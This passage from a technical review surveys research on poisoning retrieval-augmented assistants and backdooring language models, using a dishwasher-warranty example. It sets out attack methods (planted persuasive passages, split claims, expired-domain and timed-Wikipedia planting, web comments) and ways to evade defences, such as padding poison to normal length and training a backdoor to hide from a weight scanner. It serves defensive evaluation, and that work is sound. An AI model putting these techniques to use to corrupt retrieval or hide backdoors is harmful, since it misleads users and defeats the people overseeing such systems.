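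They then expanded each collection with medium and large amounts of texts containing the correct answers. The table gives ASRs on NQ and, in brackets, the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

| Attack | Original collection | Medium addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

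The genuine texts pushed planted ones out of the top five and contradicted those that remained. Persuasive writing still helped the attacks. After the medium addition, the rewritten CorruptRAG texts held fewer top-five places than the PoisonedRAG texts but succeeded more than four times as often.

CorruptRAG's figures here are for more than one planted document per question. On HotpotQA its texts filled all five retrieval places, and the benchmark's retrieval score shows that no planted texts were left over, so there must have been five per question. An attacker with only one text would probably do worse.

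For the dishwasher company, the result suggests stating the warranty on several independently controlled pages. This takes little work for a few important facts but is impractical for thousands of minor ones. The company also has to keep the extra pages current, or when the warranty changes, the outdated pages will outnumber the updated one and the system will give the old terms.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows the ASR on the original NQ collection for six of them. The last column is for JamOracle, an attack meant to make the assistant refuse to answer.

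| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | JamOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 83% | 97% |
| Filter for improbable text | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately | 31% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the model uses what it retrieves. They prevented attacks from forcing refusals but did little to stop false answers. TrustRAG, which combines such changes with a filter for suspicious texts, worked best. With it, the system still answered about 70% of questions correctly under attack. The filter for improbable text failed because false text, when fluent, is about as probable as true text.

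Some pipeline designs also resisted the attacks better than others. FLARE, which retrieves documents only when it seems necessary, often avoided the planted text by skipping retrieval. Attacks were weaker in multi-turn chats because the system rewrites each question using the conversation so far, and the final query no longer matches the one the attacker prepared for. Systems that retrieve images with text remained vulnerable, as did agents that look up past cases.

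Systems in the benchmark were also easier to attack when the retriever compared vectors by dot product rather than cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, while the dot product also grows with their lengths, which gives an attacker who knows the retriever a second way to raise a text's score.

### Varying the whole pipeline

Most of these tests change one component at a time. But in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two amounts of chunk overlap and two language models. The retrievers were BM25, an embedding model and a graph retriever, which follows links between related documents.

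A linear regression then estimated the average effect of each change. The table gives the effects in percentage points. A dash means the effect was not among the five largest that Pereira and colleagues list for that outcome.

| Change | Planted text retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
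| Embedding retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| k of 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | – | – | −5.4 |
| Adding a clean copy of the database | – | −4.4 | +6.0 | – |
| Poisoning that copy too | – | +6.2 | −6.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |

The graph retriever reduced successful attacks the most, but more than half of that reduction came from the assistant declining to answer. The embedding retriever prevented fewer attacks but produced more correct answers. Which is better depends on how much harm a refusal does. A customer with a warranty question can phone the company if the assistant declines to answer, but an assistant that often declines isn't very useful.

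Retrieving five documents instead of two raised exposure by 9.2 points, but its effect on the ASR was too small to be listed, which means it was at most 4.4 points. Retrieving more documents also brings in genuine ones, which compete with the planted one. Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered the ASR by 4.4 points, but when both copies were poisoned, the ASR was about 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database. The second copy helps because it is independent, so a backup that automatically repeats every edit would not provide the same benefit.

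Choosing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two language models, increased the ASR more than any other change. The larger model answered more often, and many of the additional answers were the attacker's. Because the study tested only two models, it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

These averages combine question sets with very different results. On HotpotQA the retrievers nearly always returned planted text at larger values of k, so a better retriever could help less than on MS-MARCO. All 432 configurations used the same 100 pairs of similar questions, so testing more configurations didn't make the questions more varied.

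The study also used only one attack. The planted documents opened with the question and repeated its main words, which raises a document's BM25 score. BM25's poor result may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the retriever.

### Chunks, paraphrases and rerankers

Pereira and colleagues found that chunking hardly mattered, but they compared only chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, which are long enough to hold most planted passages whole. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, used chunks of 128 tokens and hid the planted text inside longer documents. Earlier attacks lost much of their effect in this setup because chunk boundaries split the planted text.

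If a text of L tokens starts at a random point and chunks of C tokens don't overlap, a chunk boundary splits the text with probability (L − 1) / C, as long as L is no greater than C. For a 40-token text, that is 30% with 128-token chunks and 8% with 512-token chunks. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, which gives 89% and 22% even if each word is only one token.

Confundo is a small language model trained to write texts of about 31 words. Its training rewarded texts that ranked well with three different retrievers, worked for several wordings of the question and remained effective after a random cut. With one text per question, Confundo achieved an ASR of 88% on questions about *Harry Potter*, compared with 54% for AuthChain. When customers' wording differed from what the attacker expected, Confundo's ASR fell by 7%, while that of the older attacks fell by 40% to 50%. Its ASR stayed between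 86% and 92% across several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This weakens the reassuring result for multi-turn chats in the RAG Security Bench, where rewriting the question defeated attacks that had been tuned to only one wording. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) likewise describes an attack built for practical pipelines, using self-contained passages optimised over several versions of each question. A company that tests its assistant only with older attacks could overestimate its security, because those attacks can fail simply when a question is reworded.

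Rerankers raise the same problem. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker on ordinary questions and documents, with no poisoned examples. They planted five false documents for each question. The retriever then selected 100 candidates, and the reranker kept five. These are the ASRs on 500 NQ questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
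|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False passage without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% |

Part of the improvement may come from a step before reranking, in which the researchers appended the customer's question to every candidate. This removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained the question. The false passage without the question never had that advantage, and its ASR fell by only 9.4 points. A company that installs a reranker without this step shouldn't expect the larger reductions.

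Reranking lowered Confundo's attack success rate only from 88% to 78%. The off-the-shelf reranker in that test appears to have changed only the order of the retrieved passages, whereas the reranker in the other study could exclude a planted document.

Yang, Liang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack. One version used a focused, confident passage and needed no access to the pipeline. It succeeded 63.0% of the time against the reranker. An attacker who knew the reranker could raise this to 72.2% by altering about 1% of the characters. With only one planted document, the stronger version still succeeded on 58.6% of NQ questions, but on only 31.6% of MS-MARCO questions.

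TrustRAG reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 72.2% to 48.0%, a much weaker result than in the RAG Security Bench. It also increased the time to answer 100 questions from about 3 minutes to 17 minutes. The reranker is still worth having because it improved accuracy on ordinary questions by 4 points, but an attacker who plans for it can get past it.

### Whether models resist false context

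A model that can answer a question correctly without retrieval might reject a false document. In the RAG Security Bench, all ten language models were vulnerable, but Anthropic's Claude resisted false answers markedly better than the others. It is unclear whether Claude could answer more of the questions without retrieval or was less likely to rely on the retrieved text.

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) provide better evidence, although they studied errors that accumulate without an attacker. They turned multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles and had a language model write 12 corrupted versions of each. Some versions gave a wrong answer, some contradicted the right one, some had mistyped numbers, and some replaced the content with irrelevant filler. Five models answered 700 questions with different sets of articles. In the first four columns below,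 every retrieved article was of the type shown. In the last column, the collection mixed correct and corrupted articles.

| Model | No articles | Correct | Wrong answer | Contradiction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 81.6% |
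| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 74.7% |

Every model did worse with articles containing wrong answers than with no articles. How much a model knew didn't predict how well it resisted the wrong answers. Qwen3-32B answered more questions from memory than Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell to 29.9% with these articles, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the corrupted articles best, and the oldest, Llama 3.1 8B, did worst, but five models of very different sizes are not enough to show that newer models are generally safer. A Claude model wrote the corrupted articles, and Yang, Ma and Du acknowledge that this may have affected the results for the two Claude models.

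Typing errors and filler did much less damage, with accuracy between 88% and 99%. But the typing errors left the correct answer intact, so a page where an employee mistypes the warranty period itself should be counted with the wrong answers. The smaller effect of typing errors and filler also helps explain the high accuracy in the mixed collection, where about 79% of retrieved articles were corrupted but many had only these two kinds of corruption.

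Better reasoning can make another kind of attack easier. In *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker splits a false claim between two documents. One page might state that a different dishwasher has a one-year warranty, and another that the customer's machine has the same terms. Neither page states the false answer, so a model has to combine them to reach it. With two planted documents among the ten retrieved, the attack succeeded on 88% of NQ questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with Llama-2-7B.

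Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this attack. That is plausible, but the models also differ in age and training. With the two linked claims alone, the attack succeeded only 42% of the time against Gemini. The attacker gained the rest by adding phrases that made the documents seem authoritative and optimising them based on the model's replies. Under the same limit of two documents, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32% of the time on NQ, a third of its original rate.

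Relying on memory helps when a fact is public, stable and something the model learned correctly, but it does harm when the memory is out of date and the document is right. If the company extends its warranty from two years to three, a model that relies on its memory will keep telling customers it is two. A model that ignored documents would also lose most of the gain that Llama 3.1 made with correct articles, which raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 98.6%. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG exploit the need to accept new information by presenting falsehoods as updates.

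A model may be unable to answer questions about private or obscure facts from memory. Some of Confundo's test questions, for example, concern details of particular scenes in a novel, which a model can hardly answer without the passage. FLARE has the same limitation, because skipping retrieval protects the customer only if the model can give her warranty terms from memory.

A tester should therefore give the assistant genuine updates as well as false ones. If it rejects 90% of false warranty pages but also rejects 80% of genuine changes, it is mostly ignoring the wiki. Clear evidence of a claim's origin, such as a page that only the warranty department can edit, would be a better reason to accept the claim than agreement with the assistant's memory.

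## Tests of defences, and how the test set can decide the result

The dishwasher company can defend itself before indexing by limiting who can edit the warranty page. It can also scan a trained model for backdoors, filter documents between retrieval and generation, and trace a false answer to its source after an incident. Researchers report excellent results at all of these points, but some of the best results depend on features of the test attack that an attacker could easily leave out.

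### Checking where a document came from

A provenance check rates a document by its origin instead of its content. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes one for government assistants. As with signed memory notes, each publisher signs its documents with a secret key, and the pipeline rejects any new document without a valid signature. The retriever also multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a trust score for its source, from 1.0 for published law down to 0.1 for unsigned older material. An unsigned older page with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.09 and ranks below an agency page with a similarity of 0.6 and a trust score of 0.8, which scores 0.48.

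Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents. Signatures stopped every outsider and forger but made no difference to insiders with a valid key, who succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% if they knew the defence. Patil then added checks that flag a new document if it covers the same subject as a trusted one already in the store but differs in content. With these checks, no attack that added a new document succeeded, but insiders who edited an existing page still succeeded 17.5% of the time. The checks also depend on the existing store being clean. When 5% of it was already poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded.

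Patil reports no false positives (harmless items that a defence blocks). But a genuine warranty extension would also cover the same subject as the old page and differ from it, so the company would have to test the check on real updates before relying on it. Patil also argues that if a share p of the documents is signed, outsiders can succeed at most 1 − p times as often as before. That may hold on average across questions, but an attacker can pick a question whose answer is on an unsigned page.

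### Scanning a model for backdoors

Neither signatures on wiki pages nor ordinary malware scanners protect the company from a backdoor in its licensed base model. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, malware scanners look for harmful code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor exists only in the parameters.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for fixed triggers that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different randomness and search settings. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and puts each one before ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the replies more predictable and very different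 from the usual ones. It also produces an unusual pattern in the attention weights, which set how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The last step also needs a measure suited to the planted behaviour. The researchers measured how similar the replies were for the fixed phrase and counted security flaws for the insecure code. Neither measure would detect a slight preference for a rival's products.

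Triggers based on meaning are harder to find because the model doesn't have to leak any single string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise. It found only one text related to the backdoor among 512 sampled from the model, though this was plain sampling and not the scanner's full procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a meaning-based trigger from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

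Some poisoned models have no trigger except the task itself. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for these by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks. They pick the three tasks on which the models' next-token probabilities differ most, then search for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's. Among 108 poisoned Llama models, the method identified the right task for 56, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked most of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The method would probably miss poison already in the base model, because it looks for differences between the two models.

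### Tracing an answer back to a document

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wrongly told her the warranty lasts one year. The company knows which documents the assistant retrieved, but not which of them caused the mistake. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find out. For each document, it averages the weights on only the few tokens that the answer draws on most, because even in an influential document, most tokens have little influence.

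Several planted pages that make the same claim can split the model's attention, so that each looks unimportant. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the documents, where fewer of these pages appear together, and averages the results. In a test with planted instructions on HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it picked were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM, an earlier method that measures how the answer's probability changes with different sets of documents. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took more than 100.

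Tracing finds the text that influenced an answer, whether or not that text is true, and someone first has to notice that the answer is wrong. It also can't find a poisoned training example, because attention weights cover only the text in the prompt.

### Filters between retrieval and generation

Researchers have proposed many filters that act before the model reads the retrieved documents. A perplexity filter blocks any document whose perplexity is above a threshold, which the defender might set so that only 1% of clean documents exceed it. This can catch strings of odd characters but usually misses fluent falsehoods, as in the RAG Security Bench. A clustering filter compares the retrieved documents with one another. TrustRAG's first stage removes groups of very similar documents, because an attacker who plants five texts for one question often writes five versions of the same text.

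*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several retrieved documents. Documents can also agree because they are accurate, so this method can produce false alarms. When tuned for detection, TRACE caught more than 90% of poisoned sets in nearly all cases. A separate setting, tuned for few false alarms, kept the false-positive rate below 10%. A balanced setting caught about 88% of poisoned sets with a false-positive rate of 13%.

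On 17 retrieved sets in which at least three honest documents supported the right answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. If the dishwasher company states the warranty on several independent pages, that helps genuine documents outweigh a planted one, but it may also make TRACE more likely to raise a false alarm, though the sample is small.

### The question at the front of the poison

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested whether such filters recognise poison or only the way researchers usually write it. They took PoisonedRAG's original passages for 100 Natural Questions queries and deleted only the question that the attack's code puts at the start of each one. The false claims stayed intact, and 93% of the passages still appeared among the ten documents retrieved for their question.

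The change made RAGuard much worse at detecting poisoned passages. RAGuard is a published filter that compares the probability of a passage's two halves and checks for unusual similarity to the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned item a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The share of poisoned passages that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

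The table shows the miss rates of several filters and, in brackets, the share of clean passages they blocked. For comparison, Kumar and Sahaym included a simple check for whether the passage contains the question, shown in the last row.

| Filter | Question left in | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| RAGuard | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
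| RAGDefender, another clustering filter | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
| Check for the question | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |

The simple check matched or beat every published filter in the table when the question was left in, although it does not assess whether a passage is true. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a filter can detect false information.

The clustering filters did better because they rely on a different feature of the attack, its five similar texts per question. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG can work with one document, which leaves no group for these filters to find. Removing a lot of poison can also leave the assistant with no documents to answer from. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's own code on the top five results, planted passages filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed every document for 84.

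They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. Another five used poison with an unusual length or repeated text. In one of these, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162 words, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used poison without the question, such as rewritten genuine passages, and the other six couldn't be classified from the published material. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice. The RAG Security Bench does report false positives, but it is one of the eight whose poison contained the question, so its encouraging figures for TrustRAG need the same caution.

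Kumar and Sahaym's own tests were fairly small, with 40 questions per collection and at most about 34,000 documents. They also wrote their own versions of most of the filters. In a collection of millions of documents, probably fewer than 93% of the shortened passages would rank high enough to be retrieved. These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but they don't explain RAGuard's decline, since only the question changed.

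### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a working filter has to block everything above some threshold. Suppose clean documents score between 0.01 and 0.05, a planted one scores 0.99, and the filter blocks scores above 0.5. If the attacker rewrites the planted document to score 0.10, the filter lets it through, but the AUROC is still perfect because the document still ranks above every clean one.

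Kumar and Sahaym got a similar result with a filter they had trained for the experiment. In a medical collection, most poisoned passages had 37 to 50 words and were shorter than nearly all clean ones. The researchers padded them to normal length with words from clean passages in random order. The filter's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%, and the share of poisoned passages that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%. With a new threshold that blocked 5% of clean passages, the filter would have missed 32.1% of poisoned ones.

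The filter had learned to treat short passages as poison, so padding lowered the scores of nearly all the poisoned ones. When the researchers removed length from its inputs in separate runs, the miss rate on padded passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A filter built from decision trees missed none of them even with length included, so the failure was partly due to the original filter. But without either the question or the length difference, every version missed at least 99% of the poisoned passages.

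The random word order helped to isolate the cause, because padding with normal sentences also makes a passage read more naturally. A perplexity filter missed 36.1% of the poison when the padding was normal sentences. It missed none when the padding was scrambled, because scrambled text is improbable. A real attacker who expected a perplexity filter would use normal sentences, which defeated the trained filter almost as completely as scrambled padding did (98.5%).

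A threshold can also be too strict. The part of Localize-and-Detect that searches for repeated content had an AUROC of 0.982 when given the right task, but its fixed threshold caught only 64 of 108 poisoned models. Another 13 scored higher than every clean example but fell below the threshold. Sun and colleagues had deliberately set the threshold without using clean models, which an auditor may not have.

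### When nearly everything is clean

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms, because poison is rare. Suppose a company checks a million documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is poisoned, with a filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The filter catches 95 of the 100 poisoned documents. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 49,995. In general,

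clean documents flagged per poisoned document = false-positive rate × (1 − poison rate) / poison rate

Here, only about one in 500 flagged documents (0.2%) is poisoned. Catching all 100 poisoned documents instead of 95 would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

How much false positives matter depends on what happens to the flagged documents. A developer with plenty of web text could discard 5% of it unread, but a company that has an employee inspect every flagged page would soon find the work unmanageable. If a filter checks ten retrieved documents per question and its errors are independent, a 5% false-positive rate means that about 40% of questions lose at least one clean document (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The other documents will usually contain the answer, but the loss is serious if the missing page was the only one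 that stated the warranty.

This problem is hard to see in experiments because they use so much poison. Poison made up between 9% and 75% of the documents that the filters checked in Kumar and Sahaym's tests, whereas most questions to a real assistant would involve none.

The same calculation applies to model scanners. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a detection rate of 96.55% and a false-positive rate of 10.95% for its method of finding backdoors in small add-ons for image generators. If one add-on in 100 on a download site had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 11 clean add-ons for each backdoored one.

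Running many tests on each model makes false alarms even more likely. When Sun and colleagues searched for repeated content in all 141 tasks instead of the three most suspicious ones, they flagged 21 of 30 clean models. If the tasks were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.85% per task would produce this result.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Published attacks usually predate the defence, so their designers had no reason to avoid the features it detects. For example, an attacker who expects a filter to detect the question at the start of PoisonedRAG's poisoned texts can leave it out. A defence that stops only published attacks may rely on features that a new attack need not have.

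Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter in this way. They removed the question, edited genuine passages so that only the target fact changed, and matched the usual length. They then replaced individual words, checking up to 500 times per document whether the filter let the passage through. The filter passed 97.7% of the resulting passages, and Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend it as a defence.

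*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of its base model, without running the suspect model. For every token in the vocabulary, the scanner measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. It then compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger, but this perfect result can disappear when the test set changes.

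Khilar then designed two attacks that reduced this to zero. One leaves the scanned layers out of the poisoned training and fills them with other changes so they don't look untouched. The other adds the scanner's measurement to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learns the backdoor while the trigger's score stays low. The backdoor still worked every time under the second attack, and accuracy on ordinary requests didn't change.

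Defences can also fail against attacks that nobody designed to evade them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of BEAT, which detects inputs containing triggers, on a type of backdoor it was not built for. At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught at the same rate.

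An adaptive attack can expose a weakness in a defence but can't prove that there are none, because another attacker might find one. Wang and colleagues optimised an attack against their own defence, AttnTrace, which withstood it. This is encouraging, but a failed attack by an independent team would be stronger evidence. Certified defences avoid the problem because their guarantees cover every attack within a stated limit, but they reduce accuracy or need more computing time.

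What a scanner can detect also depends on the attacker's access. Khilar cites proofs that someone who sets the parameters of certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only plant data in an otherwise ordinary training run. Scanners may therefore be more likely to succeed against poisoned web pages than against a malicious model supplier.

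### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders reply, reasonably, that an imperfect filter can still deter many attacks if it forces a rival to plant fifty pages instead of five, or to bribe an employee. But a detection rate on old attacks doesn't show how much more effort or money an attacker would need. To measure that, a tester has to find the working attack that takes the least effort and money with the filter in place, and compare it with the one that takes the least without it.

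An evasion should count only if the document still ranks high enough for retrieval, still carries the false claim and passes the filter. Kumar and Sahaym applied this rule, and in some of their tests the changes used to evade a filter also made planted passages less likely to be retrieved. On the medical collection, removing both the question and the length difference got every retrieved passage past their trained filter, but the retriever returned only 18% of the planted passages. An attacker would have to plant more than five times as many to get the same number through. In another test, with a different retriever, five planted and five genuine passages competed for five places. Removing the question cut the average number of planted passages in the top five from 4.8 to 2.4. Even a simple check for the question could therefore make an attack noticeably harder.

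An evasion that weakens the attack less can cancel such a gain. On the same medical collection, editing genuine passages and matching their length kept 95.8% of the edited passages retrievable, and every one that was retrieved got past the filter. Khilar found a similar result with two ways of filling the scanned layers. Filling them with changes from a real clean model destroyed the attacker's backdoor in four of eight models, but random noise of the right size hid the trigger just as well and left all eight backdoors working.

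The case that signatures make attacks harder is stronger than the case for filters, because an outsider must steal a key or recruit someone who has one. In Patil's small test, no outsider succeeded against signatures. Convincing evidence for a filter would show the attack success rate at several limits on planted pages, queries and accounts, with the false-positive rate held at a level the company can accept. An independent team should also have tried to get past the filter. Even a tenfold rise in the number of pages needed would protect the company only if the rival found it hard to get that many into the index.

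## Whether planted content reaches real training sets and live services

Most experiments start with the poison already in the training set or search index. A few studies have measured how much planted material would reach either one, and several audits have looked for it in live chatbots' answers.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to plant content in training sets. The first exploits how researchers share large image collections. To avoid storing and republishing the pictures, the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

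All ten collections examined included images on expired domains that an attacker could buy. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each collection for less than $60 a year. Older collections were generally easier to poison, but new ones were vulnerable too. Compiling the list of images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

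Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection and logged requests to them, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images (0.00025%) in their own copy of a collection and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image as intended 60% of the time.

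A second way to plant content is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a false edit only has to be live when the snapshot program copies the page. Because the program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate does not account for the blocks and rate limits a mass vandal would face.

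They found no sign that anyone had used the first method. They searched two collections for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only real match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the collections have since added hashes, which let a user check that a picture is still the one the maintainer listed. Checking hashes stops this attack but also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. One collection from 2018 still had 2.9 million pictures online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

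### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. Graf and colleagues therefore studied the rest of the web, where an attacker can post comments on other people's pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the estimated probabilities of the three conditions for inclusion.

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, whose public archive supplies most of the text in many pretraining collections. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, then ran a program that extracts the readable text. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

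The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% passed all three. The overall estimate is

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who chose crawled pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 planted documents into the training set. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents gave models a gibberish backdoor. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker who skipped those pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. However, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account.

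However, 250 comments would probably not be enough for that backdoor. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much poison as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

The filters removed most of the planted comments without identifying them as planted. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. This may also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

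The main weakness of the 0.13% estimate is that the planting was simulated. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, which ran WordPress with default settings, to avoid harming real websites. Moderators and spam filters on real sites would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. The estimate also relies on one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl other pages or filter them differently.

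### Why advertisements failed, and what rewriting removed

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they checked in the same crawl. An attacker can pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of sites, which might be easier than posting comments, but Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run. At that point, 93% of the slots were still empty placeholders.

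They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame from another site, which a program extracting the page's text cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's suggested topics and stray code, not advertisers' writing. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that the site's owner places directly. That text may well reach a crawler, but an attacker would have to arrange it site by site.

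Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted material | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |
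| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is a good defence against backdoors that depend on an exact string of characters, but it does much less against a false warranty term or a biased comparison, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting might even help the attacker by making a clumsy comment look more reliable.

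### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so researchers look for planted material in its answers. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes hundreds of sites aimed at more than eighty countries and regions, with much of the text machine-translated. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Several researchers concluded that the articles were meant for machines.

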